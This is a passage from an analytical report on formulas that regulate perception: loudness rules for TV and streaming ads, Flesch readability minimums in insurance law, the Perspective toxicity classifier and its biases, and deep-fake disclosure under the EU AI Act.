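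Few proxies for perception have support this strong. But the correlations show how well the formula ranks and spaces clips, not how far its estimate would be from a particular listener's judgment. The ITU warns that the uncertainty depends on the listener, the material and the listening conditions. Its account of the tests also describes the algorithm without gating, which the ITU added in the second version, according to ATSC (2013).

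A more important limitation is that people matched the overall loudness of clips playing in a loop. They didn't rate how startling a clip was when it interrupted something else, which is closer to what television viewers complain about.

### Complaints and loud openings

Complaints to the FCC fell in the first years after the rules took effect but have since risen. The FCC's *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2025), a notice that opened a review of the rules, reports about 750 complaints about loud advertisements on broadcast, cable and satellite television in 2022, 825 in 2023 and at least 1,700 in 2024. These numbers are weak evidence about the formula, because viewers can complain about advertisements that comply with the rules and many annoyed viewers never write to the FCC. Communications Daily (2025) reports that the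 broadcasters' trade association asked the FCC for records showing what share of the complaints, if any, concerned broadcast stations.

The FCC also mentions anecdotal reports that some advertisers start with a very loud sound and then lower the volume until the average complies. The arithmetic shows how this would work. Suppose a programme averages −24 LKFS and a 30-second advertisement plays its first 5 seconds at −18. The opening is 6 dB louder than the programme and has about four times the energy. If the other 25 seconds play at −28, they have about 0.4 times the programme's energy, and the average energy of the whole advertisement is:

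(5 × 4 + 25 × 0.4) / 30 = 1

That is exactly the programme's level, so the advertisement complies. Gating makes no difference here, because −28 is well above the second threshold of −34. In other cases gating limits this technique, but only slightly. The advertiser cannot make the remainder so quiet that the algorithm discards it, so a five-second opening can be at most about 7.4 dB louder than the programme, compared with 7.8 dB without gating. The FCC asked whether the standard should use something other than simple averaging. The Hearing Loss Association of America told the agency that advertisements with intentionally loud openings can be jarring even when they comply.

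Viewers' perceptions play only a small role in enforcement. When the FCC notices a pattern of complaints, it notifies the station or operator, which then has 30 days to carry out a 24-hour check of its own broadcasts. The measurements from that check decide the outcome. The CALM Act also treats a company as compliant if it installs, uses and maintains the right equipment in a commercially reasonable way. An advertisement could therefore sound too loud to every viewer without anyone having broken the law.

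### California's extension to streaming

The CALM Act does not cover streaming. California partly filled this gap with a law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 576* (2025). Since 1 July 2026, the law has barred video streaming services with customers in the state from playing advertisements louder than the video they accompany, "consistent with" the FCC's rules. Because it relies on those rules, it shares their weakness in handling loud openings. The law gives viewers no right to sue, and The Desk's *California passes unenforceable law on loud streaming TV ads* (2025) criticises it for including no penalties.

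A second law, SB 96, will extend the rule to music and podcast services and to video-sharing sites such as YouTube and TikTok on 1 January 2027. LegiScan's *CA SB96* (2026) records its passage on 28 September 2026. The bill's sponsor argues, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 96* (2026), that loud advertisements are especially disruptive because people often listen to podcasts and music through headphones or in quiet places. In the ITU tests behind the formula, participants listened through loudspeakers at the volume of a living-room television. The tests are therefore less direct evidence for podcasts than for television, though the formula may work just as well through headphones.

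### The Flesch score in insurance law

State insurance laws use a much cruder formula. Several states follow the NAIC's *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995), a template for state legislatures that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) first adopted in 1978. Its stated purpose is to help policyholders understand their cover. Under the model act, an insurer generally cannot sell a policy unless the text scores at least 40 on the Flesch reading ease test, where a higher score means easier text:

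score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

For a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word:

206.835 − (1.015 × 20) − (84.6 × 1.5) = 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9 ≈ 59.6

This text would pass easily. At 1.5 syllables per word, its sentences could average 39 words before the score fell below 40. The NAIC does not explain in its drafting notes why it chose 40.

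The West Virginia Legislature's *Minimum policy language simplification standards* and the New Hampshire General Court's *Minimum Policy Language Simplification Standards* both set the minimum readability score at 40. The NAIC's *Readability Requirements* (2025), a chart of state rules, shows that other legislatures set different minimums.

| Minimum score | Examples | Longest average sentence that passes, at 1.5 syllables per word |
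|---|---|---|
| 40 | Arkansas, Indiana, West Virginia | 39 words |
| 45 | Connecticut, Florida | 34 words |
| 50 | Colorado (health plans and car insurance) | 29 words |

The laws also regulate appearance. The model act requires type of at least ten points and, for longer policies, a table of contents or an index. The Florida Senate's *Readable language in insurance policies* (2023) adds rules about layout and headings. A policy that meets Florida's conditions is "deemed readable", whether or not readers understand it.

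The evidence that the score measures understanding is much weaker than the evidence for the loudness formula. Rudolf Flesch published his readability formula in 1948, after fitting it to passages from a reading test for schoolchildren. Its correlation with the children's understanding of the passages was about 0.7, so it accounts for about half of the variation (the square of the correlation), compared with about 95% for the loudness formula. The ITU also tested its algorithm on the kind of material that the law regulates, while Flesch used children's reading passages, which have little in common with insurance contracts.

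Anecdotal evidence also suggests that people struggle to understand real policies. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Takes on Readability of Insurance Policies* describes a meeting at which regulators and consumer advocates complained that even text meeting the readability standards is too difficult for most consumers. Maryland's acting insurance commissioner said her own staff had struggled to work out what homeowners' policies covered for water damage. These policies may not all have been subject to a Flesch minimum, but regulators should find insurance contracts easier to understand than consumers do.

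### Raising the score without making a policy clearer

Long sentences and long words tend to accompany difficult ideas, which is why the score predicts comprehension at all. An insurer who shortens the sentences can leave the ideas as difficult as before. Take this exclusion:

"We do not cover water damage unless a pipe burst and you told us within two days."

It scores 80.1. Now split it into three sentences:

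"We do not cover water damage. A burst pipe is an exception. You must tell us within two days."

The score rises to 89.1, but the policy is less clear. In the first version, a customer can see that reporting a burst pipe late means losing cover. In the second, the deadline could be a formality, and it might apply to other claims too.

The model act counts a semicolon or colon as the end of a sentence, so an insurer can raise its score without changing a word. A 60-word sentence averaging 1.5 syllables per word scores 19.0 and fails badly. Replacing two of its commas with semicolons, so that each part has 20 words, raises the score to 59.6.

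In the calculation, the insurer may also leave out medical terms, wording that the law requires and any word that the policy defines, provided it identifies that language and certifies that the exemption applies. One reason is that some technical terms, as the NAIC points out, have no simpler equivalent. But customers still have to read the exempted words, which are often the hardest in the document.

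Both formulas are public, so anyone can work out how to satisfy them with the least effort. An advertiser who wants a louder opening must make the rest of the ad quieter, because the loudness formula measures sound energy, which largely determines how loud something seems. But an insurer can improve a readability score by splitting sentences with punctuation, without making the text easier to understand, because sentence length is only a sign of difficulty.

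### What made the formulas usable as law

The loudness and Flesch formulas are both specified so completely that two people who apply them correctly will get the same answer. Lawmakers evidently did not also require strong evidence of validity, since they wrote the Flesch score into law without it. The ITU publishes its filter settings to 14 decimal places and points manufacturers to recordings for testing their meters. The NAIC uses a dictionary to define syllables and, where a word has two accepted pronunciations, allows the shorter one. A company can therefore check its own work before the regulator does, and a regulator who disagrees can show exactly where the calculation went wrong.

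The laws also state what result is good enough. Whether 40 is the right minimum score for an insurance policy depends on how much difficulty customers should have to put up with and how much rewriting insurers should have to do, which no experiment could settle. State legislatures made that choice openly, and Colorado's set a stricter standard than Indiana's. Congress left the equivalent decision about loudness to an industry committee, although A/85 needs no fixed number because it compares each advertisement with the programme around it.

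When a rule specifies a method, regulators need to be able to update it, but no change should go unnoticed. The FCC's rules name the 2013 edition of A/85, which became binding only after the agency issued an order in 2014. A regulator could similarly write a model judge into a rule by naming the exact model and prompt. However, many companies use such models through a provider's servers, and the provider can withdraw the version that the rule depends on.

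Under the NAIC's model act, a state commissioner may approve another reading test only if it is "comparable in result" to the Flesch test. If a model judge recognised that the three short sentences about water damage are more confusing than the original one, it would measure understanding better than the Flesch test does, but the disagreement would count against its approval. The commissioner may also accept a policy that scores below 40, for instance when the lower score reflects its readability more accurately. The act does not let the commissioner reject a confusing policy that scores above 40, though other state laws may.

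California's rules for disability insurance rely less on the score. Insurers must report it, but the NAIC's chart lists no minimum. Instead, the commissioner must refuse any policy with provisions that are "unintelligible, uncertain, ambiguous, or abstruse", or likely to mislead the buyer. Because a person still decides whether the policy is clear, an insurer gains little by adding semicolons to raise the score.

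## Offensive and toxic speech

For most of the past decade, researchers and publishers used one classifier almost as if it were an official measure of offensiveness, though no legislature has adopted a formula for it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free API, which lets other companies' software send in text and receive a score. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

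### From ratings to a score

According to Nieman Lab, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment at the launch as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make you leave a discussion". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* uses "someone" instead of "you". This wording implies a different reference audience, because it concerns other people's reactions rather than the reader's own.

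Hartmann and colleagues point out two problems with the definition. It assumes that toxic comments drive people away, yet in a 2025 experiment people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The definition also required a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions let raters mark it as toxic for either reason alone. A rude joke that nobody would leave over could therefore count as toxic in the training data.

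Jigsaw's public Civil Comments dataset contains about 2 million comments from a platform that closed in 2017. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports that raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The first two answers counted as 1 and the others as 0, and the label was the average. If seven of ten raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic", the label would be 0.7. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, a model trained on such labels might then predict a 70% likelihood that someone would find the comment toxic. The label reflects how many raters object but not how strongly, so a comment that seven find mildly toxic gets the same 0.7 as one that seven find vile.

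*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Perspective's training data had grown to 38 million human-labelled records by 2022. The data covered 18 languages but was mostly English.

Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, explains that a score of 0.8 means "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. The difference can be large. Suppose that 0.8 is a correct probability for such an even mix, which means odds of 4 to 1. In Civil Comments, only about 8% of comments counted as toxic, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). The starting odds there are 8 to 92 instead of even, so the odds for this comment become:

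4 × (8 / 92) ≈ 0.35

That is a probability of 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26%. A moderator who deleted everything scoring above 0.8, believing that four in five readers would object, could be badly wrong.

### Moderation and model audits

Google's launch announcement for Perspective, *When computers learn to swear*, presented it as help for news sites, many of which had closed their comment sections because sorting through comments cost too much. Jigsaw suggested using Perspective's score to warn people about their own comments, to help moderators find the worst ones or to let readers filter what they saw. A person can still overrule the score in each of these uses.

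The documentation of the *perspective package*, a software tool for using Perspective's API, lists several experimental scores that Jigsaw trained on the decisions of New York Times moderators. One estimates how likely the moderators were to reject a comment. The reference audience for these scores is narrower, a single team applying its own rules, and the newspaper can check the scores against the team's decisions.

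Researchers used Perspective more ambitiously. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The other 18 were critiques.

A common audit uses RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a beginning and an ending. The auditor gives a language model the beginnings, has it write 25 continuations of each, and scores them with Perspective. One result is the average of the highest score for each beginning, which shows how bad the worst case is likely to be. Another is the share of beginnings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

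When developers have filtered a model's training data with Perspective, an audit that also uses Perspective can miss the damage from the filter. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect, the filter removes that text, and the model learns to write less in that dialect. Perspective then gives the model a better score, although the model now serves speakers of the dialect worse.

### Scores that changed with the model

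Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and comparing the results with the original scores, which dated from before September 2020.

| | Original scores | Scores in February 2023 |
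|---|---|---|
| Beginnings above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of beginnings | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of beginnings rated toxic fell by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%), although the sentences had not changed. A language model tested in 2023 could therefore look safer than one tested in 2020 simply because it was tested later.

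The same thing happened within HELM, a public ranking of language models that was about six months old. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 models, 13 models' results changed and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd when the share of its answers counted as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Retraining such a classifier makes sense because slurs and coded insults change. Regulators can handle changes to a loudness formula because each edition has a number and a known effective date, but Perspective's users had neither. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a ranking, to reveal any change in the classifier. Nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective after the shutdown, but Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77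 datasets.

### Dialect and race

Much of the research on who disagrees about toxicity concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 6% to "I saw him yesterday" and 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English.

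They then trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. A separate program estimated from the wording whether each tweet was in African American English or in English more typical of White Americans. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged tweets that the crowd workers had not put in the category.

| Training data | Category | African American English | White-aligned English |
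|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%). Most tweets in this collection were labeled "offensive", especially those in the dialect, so a classifier that overused the label was usually right. The table probably understates the problem, since it treats the crowd workers' labels as correct, and the workers may also have misjudged the dialect.

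An experiment in the same paper supports that suspicion. Crowd workers, 75% of them White, judged 1,351 tweets. Those who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw a note about the dialect, and to 30.1% among workers who were asked to consider the author's likely race. Asking whether a tweet was offensive to "you" instead of "someone" lowered the figure even more, to 26.9% without any note. Pairs of workers also agreed less about their own reactions (a kappa of 0.30) than about other people's (0.48).

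### Raters' attitudes

A rater's beliefs can matter more than their race. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires about their views. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, slightly higher than White raters' 3.59. The scores were much more strongly related to racist beliefs, and raters who held such beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black and White raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found harmless posts in African American English.

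The team also had 173 people rate 571 posts, six people per post, which is closer to how companies collect training data. The link with racist beliefs was weaker but still present. Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. Both correlations are low, so Perspective was a poor predictor of either group's racism ratings.

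These results complicate the usual advice to recruit a demographically balanced panel. A panel with the right shares of Black and White raters can still have too many or too few people who care about racism, which would shift the labels.

Other research found that people in groups often targeted by harassers rate comments differently from everyone else. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments, and LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, with other factors held equal. If other raters flagged 20% of comments, LGBTQ+ raters would flag about 29%. Jigsaw investigated the issue in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), using 25,500 comments, a third of which mentioned African Americans and a third LGBTQ people. Five raters from each of three groups labelled every comment. According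 to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the study found that a rater's identity significantly affects the labels.

### Many raters, and a choice of raters

Five raters from a group are enough to reveal a pattern across thousands of comments, but too few to show how the group sees any one comment. If half of a group would call a comment toxic, the share among five raters has a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points. Lora Aroyo and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with DICES, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. In one part, 123 American raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The margin is about 9 points for all 123 raters but about 20 for a subgroup of 25, so even DICES gives only a rough idea of how a small group sees one conversation.

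Someone has to decide how to combine individual ratings. Most classifiers average them, which obscures that choice. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a method that makes the choice explicit. Their model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the model draws matching raters from the dataset and combines their predicted labels.

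Suppose a comment insults a minority, and the model predicts that 80% of raters from that minority and 30% of other raters would call it toxic. A jury of 12 with two members from the minority would cast an average of 4.6 votes for "toxic" (2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3), short of a majority. With eight members from the minority, the average would be 7.6, which is a majority. In a study by Gordon and colleagues, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts.

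Jury learning suits perception criteria well because a rule that protects a particular audience can determine who sits on the jury. It relies on labels that Black raters actually gave, unlike prompting a language model to answer as a Black rater. But the verdicts are still predictions, and they will be least reliable for groups with few raters in the data. If the dataset records race and gender but not attitudes, the user also cannot control for the beliefs that mattered most in the ratings of anti-Black posts.

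### Language models as judges of offensiveness

Newer language models have not solved the problem, and all of those that Omar and colleagues tested failed on hate speech.

Researchers disagree about whether these failures mainly affect particular groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human raters on four datasets. The strongest predictor of the models' disagreements with raters was how much the raters disagreed with one another, rather than demographic differences. The study concludes that language models can label such data without substantially harming any group's representation.

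Part of this result follows mathematically from disagreement among raters, which limits how well any judge can agree with them, whether or not the judge is biased. If seven of ten raters call a comment offensive and three do not, no single label can match more than seven of them. The finding also concerns average agreement, which can be high even if a model's labels repeatedly differ from those of the same minority of raters.

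Occhipinti and colleagues did find a tilt towards White and college-educated raters. Describing a rater by several characteristics at once, such as race, gender and education, made the models' predictions of minority groups' views on offensiveness even worse. They compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and identified this training as a possible cause. The two studies are compatible if the tilt is real but smaller than the effect of plain disagreement.

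Languages other than English need separate tests. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective rated a harmless sentence, in which the writer mentions being a gay man, 30% likely to be toxic in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. These failures come from an older classifier, but the model judges in Occhipinti and colleagues' study rated only English text, so their results don't show whether they would do better in Hindi or German.

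Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and sarcasm are also difficult to judge because their meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. Perspective processed only the text, and only its first 501 characters. Hartmann and colleagues report that it overflagged reclaimed slurs, and that it and similar classifiers missed hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. A language model can use information about the speaker, the target and the earlier messages if the auditor includes it in the prompt. If the model receives only the sentence, it will do no better than a classifier at telling a joke between friends from an attack.

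Some replacements for Perspective, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that take their definition of harmful content from the prompt. This avoids Jigsaw's vague definition but, as Hartmann and colleagues warn, lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. An auditor who changes the prompt without recording the change will create the same problem as Jigsaw's unannounced retraining.

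### Rudeness and illegality

Hate speech laws require more than an insulting tone for a conviction. The EU's 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia, for example, requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Member states may choose to punish only conduct that is also threatening, abusive or insulting, or likely to disturb public order.

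A toxicity score can be high for legal speech and low for illegal speech. "You are an idiot", the example in Perspective's documentation, scores about 0.8 but does not incite hatred against anyone. A calm, grammatical post urging readers to drive a religious minority out of town is much closer to the offence of inciting hatred, though it may contain nothing that looks rude. Many hateful remarks are also legal. One of the anti-Black posts in the 2021 study by Sap and colleagues expresses a preference against Black doctors. Most readers would probably find it racist, but it does not call on anyone to do anything.

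Even so, laws about illegal speech helped create demand for tools like Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues mention Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which required platforms to remove clearly illegal content and pushed them towards automation. They also found researchers using the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging that these differ from toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 against human labels for incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold tested.

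### Automated searches for equivalent content

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered what courts can require platforms to do with automated tools. In the first case, a Facebook user shared an article in 2016 about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leading Austrian Green politician, and added a comment that the Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. Facebook did not remove the comment when she asked. A Vienna court ordered the company to stop distributing her photograph with the same allegations or words of equivalent meaning.

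EU law forbids member states from imposing a general obligation on hosting companies to monitor what users post. The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether an order covering future posts broke this rule. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the CJEU held that such an order does not necessarily break it, because a court had already examined the comment and found it illegal. Courts may order a host to remove posts identical to that comment, whoever uploads them. The order may apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

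The CJEU held that an order can cover equivalent posts only if their message is essentially unchanged and the order specifies what to look for, such as the person's name. Differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" of the post. The CJEU considered this burden acceptable because the host can use "automated search tools and technologies".

Under this arrangement, a human court decides once whether the words are defamatory, and the software only looks for repetitions. But recognising a repetition also requires judgment. If a court has banned the claim that a politician takes bribes, "She is on the take" repeats it in different words, while "It is a lie that she takes bribes" denies it in nearly the same words. A newspaper report about the case may quote the claim exactly. ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, objected that the ruling would lead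 to removals regardless of context and overlooked the limits of automated filters. Stanford CIS (2019) noted that if a host cannot be required to assess posts independently, courts seem unable to order it to have employees check the filter's decisions.

A current language model could probably distinguish the denial from the accusation, but it would have to interpret the post, which is close to the assessment that the CJEU said hosts need not make. The 2019 judgment does not settle whether a model's interpretation counts as such an assessment.

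### Filters that block lawful posts

The second case concerned copyright, but its reasoning applies to other filters too. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes services such as YouTube liable for users' unauthorised uploads unless, among other things, they make best efforts to block works that owners have identified. Poland asked the CJEU to annul the main parts of this rule, arguing that it forced services to filter uploads and so violated freedom of expression.

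In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU agreed that the EU copyright directive's rule on infringing uploads in practice requires large services to filter automatically, and that this limits freedom of expression, but upheld the rule because of its safeguards. Services must make their best efforts to block infringing uploads, but they must ensure that lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations, stay available. They cannot be required to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful. Users can complain about a blocked upload, and a person must review the decision.

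The CJEU also repeated a principle from an earlier case that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications. The court gave no figure for what would be adequate. A law that compelled platforms to delete everything above a certain toxicity score would be hard to defend under this principle, because the score is not designed to measure lawfulness.

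Both rulings limit what the law can demand of platforms. When a newspaper or social network bans rudeness under its own rules, however, its criterion is close to what Perspective measures.

### Consistency and fairness

Defenders of automated moderation can reply that people are inconsistent. Two moderators may treat the same comment differently, and the kappas of 0.30 and 0.48 among crowd workers suggest that this would be common. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time. Companies can also measure and correct its errors centrally. Jigsaw's early model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how an audit traced such errors to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. It is much harder to find and correct a similar bias in hundreds of moderators.

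But consistent errors can be less fair than random ones. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 20% of harmless posts at random, and a classifier has the error rates Sap and colleagues measured in 2019 for the smaller collection of tweets. If a tenth of harmless posts are in African American English, the classifier wrongly removes about 13% of all harmless posts.

| | Moderators with random errors | Classifier |
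|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed, African American English | 20% | 46.3% |
| Harmless posts removed, White-aligned English | 20% | 9.0% |
| Harmless posts removed, overall | 20% | 12.7% |

The classifier is better overall and more consistent than the moderators, but it removes more than twice as many posts by speakers of African American English. Appeals widen the gap because a second moderator whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would reduce wrongful removals from 20% to 4%, while running the classifier again would change nothing.

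Real moderators also make errors that are partly systematic. The classifiers learned to flag the dialect from labels that people supplied, so a fair comparison needs the moderators' error rates for each group as well. If the classifier and the moderators have the same bias, the classifier's consistency is an advantage, at least until its owner retrains it. If the classifier is worse for one group, its consistency means that its errors harm the same people every time.

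Human review corrects such errors only if the reviewers have information that the classifier lacked. In the 2019 experiment, raters who saw only the text judged the dialect harshly, but a short note about the dialect changed many of their answers.

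## Deep fakes: appearing authentic to a person

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and a large company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A business that publishes thousands of AI images a month has an obvious motive to let a model decide which ones need a label.

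The definition in Article 3(60) covers images, audio and video but not text. A company may have to label content even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. The law firm Reed Smith points out that permission from the people shown makes no difference either.

### The four parts of the definition

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, divide the definition into four parts. Content is a deep fake only if it meets all of them:

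1. It resembles its subject.
2. The subject exists.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event.
4. The content would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

A recital of the Act adds that the resemblance must be "appreciable". The European Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, though not an exact copy. The company has to compare the content objectively with the real subject and consider how far it reproduces the subject's distinctive features. Face-matching software could help with this comparison, but the Commission does not say what score would be high enough.

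The Commission reads the word "existing" broadly, to cover any subject that could plausibly exist or have existed. A realistic AI-generated customer who praises a product can count, while a dragon or an elephant driving a car does not. The word seems to exclude invented people, but Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, also argues against that reading because it would exempt much misleading content and defeat the purpose of the Act.

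This leaves the objective comparison with little effect. An invented customer has no original to compare her with, so the only question is whether she looks like a possible human being. The law firm Lewis Silkin tells advertisers that the resemblance test is now so broad that the outcome usually depends on whether the content falsely appears authentic or truthful.

Authenticity concerns where content came from and how it was made, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The results may be accurate, but the chief executive never recorded the message.

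### The audience instead of the average person

Article 50(1) lets a chatbot's provider leave out the AI notice if a reasonably observant person would not need it. To define this person, the European Commission has providers first work out who is likely to use the chatbot, and then estimate how informed and observant the average member of that audience is.

For deep fakes, the company must consider the whole foreseeable audience, including any children, older people and others who know little about AI. If the content would falsely appear authentic only to these people, that "may suffice" to make it a deep fake, so correctly predicting the average reaction is not enough.

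In practice the two tests are more similar than they sound, and both push companies towards disclosure. The average member of an audience is less well informed if the audience includes children, and the Commission does not let providers treat a public chatbot as obviously artificial if it may confuse vulnerable users.

The Commission does not say how many people an image has to fool. Suppose 3 viewers in 1,000, all over 80, would think it was authentic. Even if a model predicted that figure exactly, the company still would not know whether it had to label the image.

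A company need not consider people who see the content only because someone else shared it in a way the company could not have foreseen. Reed Smith advises businesses to document their intended audience and channels, and warns that the foreseeable audience is much wider for content designed to be shared.

Whether an image is a deep fake depends on its context as well as its audience. According to the Commission, a highly photorealistic image is more likely to be a deep fake but is not necessarily one. An AI-generated prairie behind real film actors is not a deep fake, because cinema audiences do not expect the scenery to be authentic. A fully AI-generated actor probably is, although the film can disclose this without spoiling the viewing, for instance in the credits. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated background without being a deep fake, but a generated picture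 that makes the car look better than it is would be one.

### One image, two audiences

Suppose a company generates a picture of its chief executive shaking hands with workers at a new factory that she has never visited. It prints the picture in the staff newsletter's annual joke issue, which employees know contains invented scenes. They do not expect the picture to be authentic, so it is probably not a deep fake. The company need not worry that an employee might leak it. If the company printed it in an ordinary issue instead, employees would have no reason to doubt the visit, and the picture would probably be a deep fake.

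The company then uses the same file, unchanged, in a public advertisement. The picture is now a deep fake because the audience includes children and older people, and nobody in it knows about the joke.

A poor likeness would not help the company much, because a realistic invented person is enough. Employees might notice that the face is wrong, but most members of the public have never seen the chief executive and would just see a realistic businesswoman at a factory.

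| What the test depends on | Newsletter (joke issue) | Advertisement | Does a model that sees only the image know this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How realistic the picture looks | Very | Very | Yes |
| Whether such a person and scene could exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the chief executive really looks like | Employees know | Most viewers do not | Only if she is famous |
| Whether the visit took place | No | No | No |
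| Who will see the picture | 400 employees | The general public | No |
| What those viewers expect | Invented scenes | A real event | No |
| How many in each group would believe it | Probably very few | Unknown | No, it has to predict this |

The company can put most of the missing information in the prompt, such as photographs of the chief executive and a description of the newsletter's readers. It cannot supply the last item, because that is what it wants the model to work out.

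### How well people recognise AI images

Recent studies differ widely on how often people can tell AI images from real photographs, largely because they used different images. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 adults on real portraits and AI versions of them. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kind of photograph people submit in disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels and spoiled food. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult cases. Two other studies, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) and *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), report results for AI images and real photographs separately.

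| Study | Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Portraits, group pictures and others | 76% of AI images, 74% of real photographs |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence in everyday disputes | 65% of AI images, 64% of real photographs |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday scenes | 58% of AI images, 80% of real photographs |
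| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Special scenarios | 40% of AI images, 79% of real photographs |
| Pavão | Deliberately difficult images | 54% |

An average is a poor guide to a particular image, which is what Article 50(4) requires a company to assess. In *Characterizing Photorealism*, the share of people who recognised an AI image ranged from 32% for the most convincing to 99% for the least. Recognition also varies by generator. Tan and colleagues' participants recognised 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, no better than guessing.

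Whether a deep fake appears authentic also depends on the viewer. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the portrait data and found that people in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and people in their sixties 65.9%. Each age group mistook AI portraits for real ones about as often as the reverse, so roughly 12% of the AI portraits fooled the younger group and 34% the older one. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers, though few older people used computers.

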